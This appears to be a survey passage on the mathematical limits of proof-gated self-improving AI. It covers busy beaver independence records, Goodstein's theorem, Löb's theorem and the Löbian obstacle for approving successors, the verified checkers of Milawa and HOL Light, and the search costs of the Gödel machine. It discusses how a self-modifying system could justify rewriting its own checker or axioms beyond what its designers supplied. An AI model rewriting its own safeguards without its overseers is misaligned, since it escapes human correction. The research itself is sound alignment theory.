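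The difficulty is making the machine small. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, gave the first explicit machine, with 7,910 states. It tests a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman rather than searching directly for a contradiction, and it depends on a result of Friedman's that has no published proof. Proving that the machine runs forever also requires an assumption stronger than the consistency of ZFC. In *Three announcements*, Scott Aaronson reports that Stefan O'Rear had written a program that searches directly for contradictions. If someone could compile it into a Turing machine, this assumption would no longer be needed. The table lists the main records from BusyBeaverWiki.

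| Date | States | Found by | Linked formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | None |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear | None |
| July 2024 | 643 | Rohan Ridenour | None |
| 19 August 2025 | 432 | Andrew J. Wade | None |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid | None |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, with ChatGPT | Rocq, written with Claude |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | Rocq, written with GPT and Claude |
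| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq, written with Claude |

A 215-state machine's table fits into about 4,200 bits, or roughly half a kilobyte, so a program can be very short even when ZF cannot settle whether it halts. Peano arithmetic (PA) is weaker than ZF, so it cannot settle whether this machine halts either. The machine is smaller than the 372-state one that Matthew House built for PA in February 2026 and the 238-state one that Mira announced in September.

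Each record is an upper bound on the size at which ZF first fails, because ZF may also be unable to settle some smaller machine for a reason nobody has noticed. The lower bound is six states, since ZF settles all machines with five. Raising it to seven would require a ZF proof for every six-state machine, including Antihydra. Blanchard and colleagues predict, with some irony given the earlier predictions, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

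Showing that ZF cannot settle Antihydra would be hard too. The programs that ZF is known to be unable to settle have a search for contradictions, or something close to it, built into them. Nobody designed Antihydra, so someone would have to find such a thing already in it. Forcing, the method Paul Cohen used to show that ZFC cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, doesn't help because it never changes whether a program halts.

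Aaronson once conjectured that ZF cannot prove the value of S(20) and that PA cannot prove the value of S(10). In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he suggests that ZFC may fail at seven, eight or nine states, because S(6) turned out to be far larger than people had thought. Writing it down takes several levels of repeated exponentiation. When a reader asked why this should matter, he replied, "Truthfully I have no idea", but added that he ought to lower his estimate. The evidence is indirect, because it concerns machines that halt, and T can in principle always prove that a halting machine halts. It does show that six-state machines can behave in very complicated ways.

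The gap runs from six states to 215, and the upper end reflects programming skill more than where unprovability first arises. The record fell by half between August 2025 and October 2026 because people and AI systems found shorter ways to write a proof search. A self-modifier would encounter such a program only if someone had put a proof search into its code.

### Programs that halt, although Peano arithmetic cannot prove it

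Some unprovable statements contain no visible reference to proofs. In 1944, Reuben Goodstein described sequences that start with a number written in base 2, including the exponents, so that 4 becomes 2². Replacing every 2 with 3 gives 3³ = 27, and subtracting 1 gives 26. The next step writes 26 in base 3, replaces every 3 with 4, and subtracts 1, and so on. A program that computes the sequence and stops when it reaches 0 is a few lines long.

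| Base | Value | Value written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The values grow, yet the sequence eventually reaches 0, after roughly 7 × 10^121,210,694 steps. The reason is in the last column, where ω stands for the first infinite ordinal, a number that comes after all the natural numbers. Changing the base does not affect the entry in this column, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the process ends from any starting number.

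ZF can carry out this argument in full, but PA can carry it out only in part. Larger starting numbers need taller towers such as ω^(ω^ω). For any one tower, PA can prove that a sequence decreasing from it must end, but no single proof in PA covers all the towers. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved Con(PA) using an induction that does cover them all, so PA cannot justify that induction. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that no other argument in PA can show that the program halts for every starting number. PA does prove that it halts for each particular starting number, because each of these claims is a true Σ1 statement.

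Kirby and Paris gave a second example, the hydra game. A hydra is a finite tree whose tips are heads. Hercules cuts off one head at a time, and after the nth cut the hydra grows n new copies of the damaged part, one level further down. Hercules always wins, no matter which heads he chooses, but PA cannot prove this.

Paris and Leo Harrington had found an example in ordinary combinatorics in 1977. They started from the finite version of Ramsey's theorem, which PA proves. It says that if N is large enough, then however each group of k numbers from 1 to N is given one of c colours, some set of at least m numbers has all its groups of k in a single colour. Paris and Harrington also required the set to have at least as many members as its smallest number. ZF proves that a large enough N still exists for all k, c and m, but PA does not.

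PA can't prove these theorems because the numbers in them grow too fast. The length of a Goodstein sequence, as a function of its starting number, eventually grows faster than any function computed by a program that PA proves always halts. Programs that people can use don't run for that long. A designer who needs such a theorem can choose ZF as T.

A case from programming suggests that even these theorems are needed less often than they seem. In 1982 Nachum Dershowitz gave a method for proving that a system of rules for simplifying expressions always stops. His method relies on Kruskal's tree theorem, by which any infinite list of finite trees contains a tree that fits inside a later one. PA cannot prove that theorem, but Wilfried Buchholz showed in 1995 that whenever either of two standard versions of the method proves that a particular finite list of rules always stops, a fragment of PA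 can prove it too.

### How much strength ordinary mathematics uses

Reverse mathematics, a field that Friedman founded in the 1970s and Stephen Simpson developed, studies which axioms a theorem needs. Researchers start from a weak system, find an axiom that suffices to prove the theorem, and then try to derive that axiom from the theorem. If they succeed, no weaker axiom would have been enough. For example, the theorem that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence needs a system that proves exactly the same statements about natural numbers as PA. Most theorems that researchers have tested this way match one of five systems, and ZF is far stronger than all five.

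Solomon Feferman argued in the early 1990s that nearly all the mathematics used in science fits into a system that proves nothing about natural numbers that PA cannot prove. Friedman went further in 1999 with his grand conjecture that elementary function arithmetic, a small part of PA, can prove every theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics* that concerns only finite objects. That would include Fermat's Last Theorem, whose published proof uses methods usually set up with axioms beyond ZFC. Colin McLarty has shown that a system much weaker than ZF supports the general theory behind those methods, but nobody has shown that elementary function arithmetic proves the theorem.

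If this picture is right, a checker based on ZF is much stronger than it needs to be. But journals are a biased sample, because they print what people have managed to prove. A true statement that ZF cannot prove would remain a conjecture and never be counted. The Riemann hypothesis is a better test than a published theorem, because it was famous for more than a century before anyone knew whether a proof existed. Alpöge and Claude have since proved it, but a single case cannot settle the question.

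Friedman himself has spent decades looking for the opposite kind of evidence. He constructs concrete statements, often about finite sets or graphs, that ZFC alone cannot prove but that follow from large cardinal axioms. These axioms assert the existence of infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. The 7,910-state machine is based on one of his statements. His examples show that an unprovable statement need not mention proofs or programs. Sceptics reply that he was looking for unprovable statements, and that no mathematician had come across these ones in other work.

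Two results place unprovable statements inside established fields. *A true $\Pi^0_1$ sentence independence of PA* (2026) gives a question about exact tilings with copies of two finite tiles that ZFC cannot settle. *Turing universality, computability, and incompleteness in hypergraph Turán theory* (2026) is closer to self-improvement. Turán theory asks how dense a network can be if it must avoid certain patterns. For every consistent extension of ZFC whose axioms a program can list, there is a set of patterns and a construction that avoids them. The extension can prove how dense the construction is, but not that nothing denser is possible. The construction is in fact the densest possible, because any denser one would yield a finite record of a certain program halting, and that program never halts.

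A proof-gated self-modifier faces a similar question when it has to prove that switching now is better than continuing to search. However, both results translate a Gödel-style sentence into tiles or forbidden patterns. They show that an ordinary subject can contain unprovable cases, but leave open whether any case people had already asked about is unprovable.

### Counting sentences and counting programs

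Another approach is to ask what share of all statements or programs is affected by unprovability. The two best-known answers suggest opposite conclusions. In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* (2005), Calude and Jürgensen announced that the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable in T tends to zero as n grows, while the probability that a sentence is true stays above zero. If so, almost all long true sentences would be unprovable in T.

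*Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (2023) identifies true sentences that T cannot prove among those of the form "the string x has no description less than half as long as x". Most strings are patternless, so most of these sentences are true, but T proves only finitely many of them. If T proved infinitely many, a short program could search T's proofs for the first such x of some large length and print it, and that program would be a description of x less than half as long as x. Apart from x, each sentence needs only a fixed number of symbols, so these sentences make up a steady share of all long sentences.

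This supports only the weaker claim that the share of true but unprovable sentences stays above zero. The stronger claim announced fails for any ordinary language. Adding "or 0 = 0" to any sentence makes it provable, and the addition has a fixed length, so the share of provable sentences also stays above zero. Similarly, if T is consistent, adding "and Con(T)" to a provable sentence makes it unprovable but leaves it true. Such shares depend heavily on how much padding the language allows, and are weak evidence about the sentences a self-modifier would need to prove.

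Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, instead measure the share of programs for which halting can be decided. They consider Turing machines whose tape has a left end and whose computation stops if the head moves past it. A fast algorithm runs an n-state program for n steps and checks whether it has halted or its head has moved off the tape. This correctly decides halting for a share of n-state programs that approaches 100% as n grows.

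It works because a random program with many states keeps entering states it has not used before. Each new state is equally likely to send the head left or right, so the head moves like a random walk that starts at the end of the tape and eventually steps off it. Almost all programs therefore crash before doing anything interesting. The argument fails for tapes that are endless in both directions, the kind busy beaver machines use. According to *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015), the question was still open for such tapes.

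Hamkins and Miasnikov warn against drawing strong conclusions from such counts. For example, if files that don't compile count as C++ programs, almost every C++ program is trivial. A self-modifier does not draw its candidates at random from all strings or all tables, so neither density result applies to it directly.

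## Can a proof-gated system ever approve a stronger checker for itself?

Most of the unprovable programs described so far were designed to be unprovable, whereas a stronger checker could have practical uses for a self-improving system. With more axioms, the system could certify more rewrites, and some of its proofs would be shorter. But it has to approve the new checker using the old one, and the old one can prove very little about its own reliability.

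### Löb's theorem

Suppose a machine that reasons in T learns that T proves a statement A, but doesn't have the proof. To conclude that A is true, it needs the premise "if T proves A, then A". The reflection principle for T consists of this premise for every statement A, and anyone who thinks T is sound accepts all of it. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove the premise for A only if it can also prove A itself, which makes the premise unnecessary.

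Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A" but does not prove A. Then adding "not A" to T gives a consistent system U. From the premise and "not A", U proves that T does not prove A. U can also prove that it is consistent exactly when T does not prove A. So U proves its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do. T must therefore prove A.

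The same trouble arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most formal models of agents. These logics contain principles such as "whatever an agent knows is true" and become inconsistent once they can express sentences about themselves. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this inconsistency.

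### Handing over to a successor

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine M that may perform an action only after proving a statement A. M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in a formal system T, and the assistant reports that it has found a proof of A. M can prove that the assistant works correctly, and hence that T proves A, but it can't conclude A from this. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though the outcome is certain. If the proof is too long to write out, M can't perform the action.

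A small change to the rules solves this by letting M act on a proof of "T proves A" as well as on a proof of A. The change doesn't help with some statements about all numbers, because M may prove that, for every n, T proves A(n), and still be unable to prove that A(n) holds for every n. Goodstein's theorem, which says that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero, is an example when T is PA. PA proves that for each starting number there is a PA proof that the sequence reaches zero, but it cannot prove the theorem itself.

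Approving a successor is harder still, because M has to approve all the successor's future decisions at once, before anyone knows what they will be. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, in a repeating pattern like tiles. They called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive it for a simple agent that makes one observation o and then chooses one action. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component may suggest another action a, together with a proof in T that

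EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default)

where EU is expected utility. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a, and otherwise it takes the default.

Now let a be a rewrite that creates a successor of the same design, with its own default and with a checker for a system T′. The natural argument for the rewrite has five steps:

1. Whatever it observes, the successor takes either its default action or an action that T′ proves to be at least as good. T can prove this by examining the successor's code.
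2. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is.
3. So the successor does at least as well as its default.
4. The successor's default does at least as well as the old agent's default. This depends on the environment, and we assume that T can prove it.
5. So the rewrite is at least as good as the old default.

Step 2 is the reflection principle for T′, restricted to comparisons between actions. If T′ is T, Löb's theorem implies that T can prove step 2 only if it also proves that no possible action is worse than the successor's default. The argument therefore fails even when the successor is an exact copy of the agent. It also fails when T′ is T with extra axioms, because every proof in T is also a proof in T′.

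In an online discussion, *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant granted that a gate requiring safety proofs would block some safe changes, but didn't find this very restrictive. Another replied that those changes were not the reason for concern. The Löbian obstacle blocks the obvious proof even for changes that everyone can see are safe, which is a more serious problem than losing a few oddly written programs.

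A system that contains its own reflection principle is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem, so T cannot safely have step 2 as an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with an agent whose goal is that someone presses a button, no matter when. The agent can press it now or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice again. It argues that after waiting it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the goal is achieved, so it can wait. The same argument works at every later step, so the button is never pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle must also avoid this paradox.

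### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine fits this pattern if its default is to keep running unchanged. Its target theorem compares switching now with continuing to search for proofs. T cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule out that the machine, if it keeps searching, will find a contradiction, use it to "prove" a target theorem about arbitrary code, and by luck install the best possible code. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing to search.

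That conclusion is too general, because T can compare two futures without evaluating either. Suppose a rewrite speeds up the problem solver without changing the steps or timing of the proof search. Both versions then find the same proofs and make the same later rewrites. T may be able to prove that the new version earns more before those later rewrites, whatever they are worth.

A rewrite that speeds up proof search lets the machine make later rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good. Schmidhuber's example, a faster subroutine in the proof searcher, can be simple to justify if the machine spends the time saved on its ordinary task, but the Löbian obstacle returns if it spends that time on more proof search.

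### A new checker with the old axioms

A designer can avoid the reflection principle by asking for less. Instead of a proof that the new checker accepts only true statements, the gate can require a proof that it accepts only what the old checker could also have accepted. Milawa, a theorem prover written by Jared Davis, works this way. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe its "switch" command, which replaces the proof checker with a program that the user supplies. Before switching, the user must prove a "fidelity claim" about the new program. Roughly, it is:

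for every x, if the new checker accepts x as a proof, then the original checker accepts some proof p with the same conclusion.

This claim compares two programs and does not mention truth, so Löb's theorem does not prevent Milawa from proving it.

The original checker accepts only very small steps. For example, it has no rule for turning "A or B" into "B or A", so a proof must first introduce "not A or A" and then combine it with "A or B" to get "B or A". A user can write a function that fills in these steps, and prove that its output is always a valid proof with the right conclusion. A new checker may then treat the whole change as one step.

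Davis built a chain of checkers in this way, from Level 2, which adds rules of propositional logic, to Level 11, which can apply a sequence of proof-finding methods as a single step. The later checkers accept much shorter proofs, but the set of provable theorems stays the same. According to Myreen (2019), the proofs for the chain fill a 4-gigabyte file and take 16 hours to run.

Milawa can't establish that its own original checker is reliable, so Davis and Myreen did this in another theorem prover, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700-line core follows the logic, and that the Lisp system underneath runs the core correctly. The Lisp system includes 8,200 lines of verified machine code and an unverified 200-line C program. Their final theorem is that Milawa never proves a false statement, whatever checkers the user switches to.

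### A new checker with more axioms

A checker for a strictly stronger system fails Milawa's test by definition, since it accepts some statement that the old checker can't. To approve one, the gate would instead have to require a proof that the new system is sound, or at least consistent. If the new system includes T, its consistency implies Con(T), so T can't prove that the new system is consistent.

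Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, ran into this limit when he used the theorem prover HOL Light to verify itself. Users have to trust about 400 lines of HOL Light's code. Its logic, HOL, cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so Harrison proved two similar results. HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent, and HOL with one additional axiom proves that full HOL is consistent.

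Without the axiom of infinity, finite sets are enough to interpret everything in HOL, and full HOL has an infinite set that contains all of them. With the axiom of infinity, the interpretation needs the set of natural numbers, the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. HOL can't prove that any single set is large enough to hold this whole sequence, so the additional axiom provides one. ZF proves that such a set exists, so the additional axiom is hardly controversial.

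Harrison's restricted result is still useful for finding programming errors. Almost all the known bugs in versions of HOL involved renaming variables and led to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. A bug in HOL Light could in principle produce a false proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison thought this unlikely and pointed out that a different theorem prover could recheck the proof.

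Work on Lean also separates errors in the code from doubts about the axioms. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a Lean checker written in Lean. It can check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and is 20% to 50% slower than the original C++ checker. Because it is a Lean program, people can use Lean to prove that it follows Lean's rules. Carneiro reports the first steps towards such a proof and plans to use it to justify future changes to the checker. Incompleteness does not prevent this, but proving that the rules themselves are consistent requires an assumption from outside them, such as the existence of infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals.

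Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, use a strongly inaccessible cardinal to infer A from "HOL proves A" in HOL4, for most statements A. One application is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file, but can replace itself with an updated version. In a simple design, the system accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement and leaves the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged. The designers then need to show only once that the checker is sound. If updates may change the mechanism too, the designers need a form of reflection that they can use repeatedly.

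### Counting down, and not saying from where

The simplest way to get repeated approvals is to let each successor use a weaker system. Fallenstein and Soares start with ZFC as T₀. They add the reflection principle for T₀ to get T₁, the one for T₁ to get T₂, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆. After seven rewrites, the current agent reasons only in ZFC and can't approve another successor by this argument. They find this unsatisfactory.

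In practice, the limit on rewrites can be generous. A designer could start with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, and the last agent in the line would still have all of ZFC. The existence of a single strongly inaccessible cardinal guarantees that all these systems are consistent. The designer doesn't have to fix the number of rewrites in advance. The union of all the systems contains the reflection principle for each of them, so an agent that starts from the union can choose at its first rewrite how many more to allow.

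ZF can also take one step down without new axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar mention that set theorists have shown that ZF proves the reflection premise for any fixed finite list of its own axioms. The successor could therefore keep every ZF axiom ever used in a published proof.

The systems don't have to run out. In 2013 Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each proves the reflection principle for the next, restricted to Π1 statements such as "the AI does not destroy the world up to time n, for any n". Fallenstein and Soares show how to express a comparison of total future rewards in this form, provided that later rewards count for less and everything involved is computable. An agent can then approve successors indefinitely.

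Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's method of parametric polymorphism keeps a countdown but leaves its starting point unspecified. Weaver's version adds to T a substitute for truth, the predicate "is assertible", written □. It has a rule that A implies □A but no rule that □A implies A. The new system proves that everything it proves is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the system has no way to infer A from □A. M may now act on □A as well as on A. This covers the assistant's report and the Goodstein case, since Weaver's rules allow the step from "A(n) is assertible for every n" to "it is assertible that A(n) holds for every n". If T is sound, the new system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

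For a line of successors, Weaver uses an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, with the axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for every i. Agent i may act only if it proves the statement "this action achieves the goal" with κᵢ boxes in front, where each box means "it is assertible that". Approving a successor adds one box to the successor's requirement of κᵢ₊₁, which gives the κᵢ boxes that agent i needs. All the agents reason in the same system, and their requirements are equivalent in effect because no κ has a definite value.

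This approach requires strange axioms. No ordinary numbers satisfy all of them, because κ₁ would have to be larger than every number. But any one proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, and large enough numbers satisfy those. Weaver thinks some such oddity is probably unavoidable unless one changes the problem.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a related method, model polymorphism, in HOL4. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v of the operating system, along with the later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. To install v, someone must prove that, for every t, Safe(t, v) holds if there are t distinct strongly inaccessible cardinals. Given one more cardinal, HOL4 can conclude Safe(t, v) from the existence of this proof. The version that installed v is then safe for t + 1 updates. Version v can apply the same rule to its own successor, since the number of remaining updates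 and the number of cardinals both fall by one with each update. The designers still have to assume at the start that there are enough cardinals for every t.

A system with such assumptions in reserve can approve a checker stronger than the one it currently runs. Fallenstein and Kumar propose an extensible version of HOL that would accept any new checker with a proof of soundness, even if it proves more than the old one. The approving system could then replace a checker for plain HOL with one that has an extra axiom, if it can prove that the axiom is true. However, it can never prove the soundness of a checker as strong as the whole approving system, so it must have the reserve assumptions from the beginning.

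### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns proof, so several researchers have tried to replace proofs with probabilities. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that one can assign a probability P(A) to every statement A of a language, including statements about P itself, so that P is almost perfectly accurate about its own values. Whenever P(A) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, P gives probability 1 to the statement that it does. No program can compute this P. It also does not solve the problem of successors, since the procrastination paradox reappears in almost the same form, as Fallenstein and Soares report.

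In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them each day. No efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts against these probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

Such a program can gain confidence in a system stronger than T. On day n, it assigns a probability to the claim that the system has no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n), where f is any computable function, however fast it grows. If the system is consistent and its axioms can be listed by a program, this probability approaches 1 as n grows. But there is no useful bound on how many days this takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. If T can't prove that the system is consistent, the probability of full consistency stays below 1 even in the limit. A gate also needs the system's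 axioms to be sound, which consistency doesn't guarantee.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that certain agents have no reason to modify themselves. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which chooses the response to each observation that looks best according to the agent's original beliefs. The proofs assume that the environment reacts only to what an agent does, not to how its code works. For the more realistic kind of agent, they also assume that its separate decisions never work against each other. Demski and colleagues concede that the second assumption comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. The result concerns agents that keep their present decision rule, so it leaves open when an agent would be right to adopt a stronger one.

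*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers heuristic estimators, which estimate a quantity from arguments weaker than proofs and revise the estimate when new arguments arrive. If someone shows that a good argument for a large value exists, the estimate could rise before anyone produces that argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule out this form of self-trust, but the paper only calls it plausible. In all these approaches the system acts on a judgement that may be wrong, so its gate no longer requires proof.

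### Choosing the next axiom

Designers can also extend the axioms. If they believed that T was sound when they chose it, they have equally good reason to accept its reflection principle. The enlarged system has a reflection principle of its own, so they can repeat the step. In 1939, Alan Turing studied sequences of systems built this way, and Solomon Feferman extended the work in 1962. After infinitely many steps, one takes the union of all the systems so far and continues, so numbering the systems requires ordinals.

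The first steps make significant new theorems provable. If we add to PA its reflection principle, in the form that covers statements about a variable n, the new system proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, which PA alone cannot prove.

Turing and Feferman showed that, in a technical sense, such sequences prove every true statement of arithmetic. Fallenstein and Kumar caution that this result is less of an escape from incompleteness than it appears. Turing's argument for Π1 statements shows why. Let A be a true Π1 statement, and let T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on be a sequence in which each system adds the consistency statement of the one before. A program lists the axioms of a system U by carrying out the checks in A one by one and, after each success, adding the axioms of the next system in the sequence. If a check ever fails, the program adds the axiom that U is consistent.

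If A were false, U would contain its own consistency statement and would therefore be inconsistent. The system after U has Con(U) as an axiom and can formalize this reasoning, so it proves A.

But the method gives no new way to find out whether A is true, and we have to know that before we can tell whether to take the next step. If A is true, U is the union of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and the step is safe. If A is false, U is inconsistent, and so is the system after it. The difficulty has moved from proving A to recognising a correct description of the next system. No program can always choose correctly, because one that reached every true statement this way without error could list all the truths of arithmetic, which no program can do.

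Some axioms don't come from reflection. For example, believing that ZFC is sound does not commit anyone to large cardinal axioms. Set theorists argue for them from their consequences and from how well they fit with other axioms, and there is no agreed procedure that a program could follow to choose among them. A false axiom could do more harm than having no new axiom, since it can lead the checker to accept a change that makes the system worse.

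### The cost of keeping the original axioms

Suppose the designer keeps T forever and lets the system improve everything else, including the problem solver, the proof search and the compiler. The checker's code can change too, if the new code meets Milawa's standard. Weaver suggests letting a successor look for proofs without letting it act, which could amount to protecting part of the machine's code from rewrites. The protected part checks each finished proof before the system acts. This check works whether or not the program that found the proof is reliable, so it doesn't require the reflection principle.

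This arrangement takes some time and memory because the successor must supply a complete proof, not just a report that one exists. Milawa's later checkers reduce both by accepting large steps. The arrangement also works best when the gate applies a standard that does not depend on the value of future rewrites, such as "returns the same output in fewer steps". The Gödel machine's target theorem compares all future utility, so it is much more exposed to the Löbian obstacle.

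The system still cannot approve rewrites whose benefits can be proved only from stronger axioms. If T is ZFC, the known examples are artificial, so keeping the axioms fixed probably reduces performance only slightly, even over many rounds of improvement.

A fixed checker limits a system's independence more than its performance. The system can't justify moving to stronger axioms than the ones its designers provided, so it has to wait for people to supply them. This matters little while the designers are available, but more if the system must run for a long time without them. The system also depends on its designers to correct any false axiom they chose. If that axiom is consistent with the others, no proof from these axioms will produce a contradiction that reveals the mistake.

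## How much does the cost of finding proofs exclude?

A self-modifier with fixed axioms still has to find the proofs that those axioms allow. The search methods with the best theoretical guarantees would need longer than the age of the universe to find even short proofs. Provers that learn from earlier proofs need far less computation, and in 2026 they proved statements that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

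### Trying every proof technique

The Gödel machine starts with Schmidhuber's Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), which applies Levin search to proof techniques, the small programs that write proofs. Each technique w of l bits gets a share P(w) = 2⁻ˡ of the running time, and the shares add up to at most 1.

The search runs in phases. In phase i, BIOPS takes each technique w whose share P(w) is at least 2⁻ⁱ, runs it for 2ⁱ · P(w) steps, and then undoes its changes to the memory. Phase 10, for example, runs at most 1,024 steps in total, and a technique of three bits gets 128 of them. A technique that needs f(k) steps for a task of difficulty k finishes in the first phase that gives it that many. All the phases up to and including that one take fewer than 4 · f(k)/P(w) steps, not counting the time spent undoing changes.

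Since P(w) does not depend on k, Schmidhuber can say that BIOPS has the same order of running time as the best technique. This ignores the constant factor 1/P(w). For a technique of 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen characters of text, that factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 40,000 years for each step of the technique, or about 40 billion years for a technique that takes a million steps.

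BIOPS is still much better than listing all proofs in order of size, because a short technique can generate a long proof. To prove that a program halts after a million steps, a technique needs only a loop that runs the program and records each step as a line of the proof. Listing all proofs in order of size would take time exponential in the length of that proof.

Schmidhuber addresses the large constant by letting the machine rewrite its own proof searcher, whereas Levin's and Hutter's methods never change theirs. But the original searcher has to find the first such rewrite, so the full constant still applies to that search. After that, the machine can build on its successes. In one version, it keeps every technique that has proved a target theorem, and new techniques can copy or call it. Suppose that 80 of the 100 bits repeat an earlier technique and that ten bits are enough to refer to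 it. The new technique then has 30 bits, and the constant falls from 10³⁰ to about a billion. The designer can also add useful theorems as axioms at the start, so that the machine does not have to prove them. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems to add.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's algorithm M, which looks for programs that provably solve a given problem, pays for its search in a different way. It gives 10% of its time to listing proofs, 10% to calculating the time bounds of the programs found so far, and 80% to running the program with the best bound. Besides the factor of 5, its guarantee contains two constants for each program p with a proved time bound t_p: d_p multiplies the time needed to calculate the bound, and c_p is simply added. Hutter gives these estimates for them, with l standing for length in bits:

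d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p) + l(t_p))

c_p = 40 · 2^(l(proof) + 1) · O(l(proof)²)

The power of 2 in c_p is the number of bit strings no longer than the proof, and the squared term is the time needed to check one of them.

Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n-by-n tables of numbers. The textbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes about n^2.81 for large n. Hutter pointed out that if a faster method existed, M would already match it to within a factor of 5, apart from the added constant. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), thezvi reports that an OpenAI model proved in October 2026 that the best possible exponent is at most 2.25. If T can prove this too, M has had roughly that exponent since Hutter published it in 2002, when nobody knew that such a method existed.

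Nobody could have used it, though, because even if the proof were only 1,000 bits long, c_p would exceed 10³⁰² steps. Hutter's guarantee would then improve on the textbook method only for tables with more than 10¹⁰⁰ rows. M can store its place in the list of proofs between inputs, so it runs those steps only once, but that is still too many.

The guarantee covers only provably correct programs. It is much weaker for programs without a good time bound that is quick to calculate, which include many that plan the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For these programs, the constant d_p multiplies the whole running time, and d_p is more than 5 × 10³¹ for a program of 100 bits. Schmidhuber adds that M does unnecessary work, because it looks for programs that are correct on every input even when the user wants a single answer.

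### Why target theorems are hard

The Gödel machine has to prove only what affects its utility, but that can be much harder than proving that some new code is faster. Suppose a machine earns one unit of reward per step and has a billion steps left. A rewrite would raise this to 1.1 units per step but delete the proof searcher, so switching now would yield 1.1 billion units. If the searcher, left running, would find a rewrite worth 1.2 units per step within the next million steps, waiting would yield almost 1.2 billion. The target theorem for the first rewrite, that switching now yields more than continuing to search, is then false, although the rewrite is better than the current code.

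The target theorem is true if the searcher would find nothing better. But to prove it, the machine has to show that the searcher won't find a rewrite worth 1.2 units per step within the next 500 million steps, since finding one by then would still make waiting the better choice. The most direct proof is a record of what the searcher does in those steps. Producing that record takes at least as long as waiting, so the proof would come too late to be useful. A shorter proof needs a general reason why the search will fail.

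Schmidhuber's examples of easy target theorems avoid this problem. In one, the machine begins with a long set-up phase that brings no reward, although pressing a lever would give the maximum possible reward. No later discovery could beat pressing the lever at every step, so a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up phase and press the lever instead.

In another example, the machine's fridge is empty and the shops close in half an hour. Here Schmidhuber uses a weaker target theorem, which requires only that switching be at least as good as not switching. The rewrite sends the machine to the shop and leaves every later decision open, so the proof can deal mainly with the next half-hour.

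The proof also has to describe the machine's memory at a future time t₁, while the search for the proof is changing that memory. The machine can record the contents of its memory as theorems, but some parts change as it reads them. Schmidhuber's design does not let the machine record those parts, so a proof has to deduce their contents from the code.

### Attempts to build the machine

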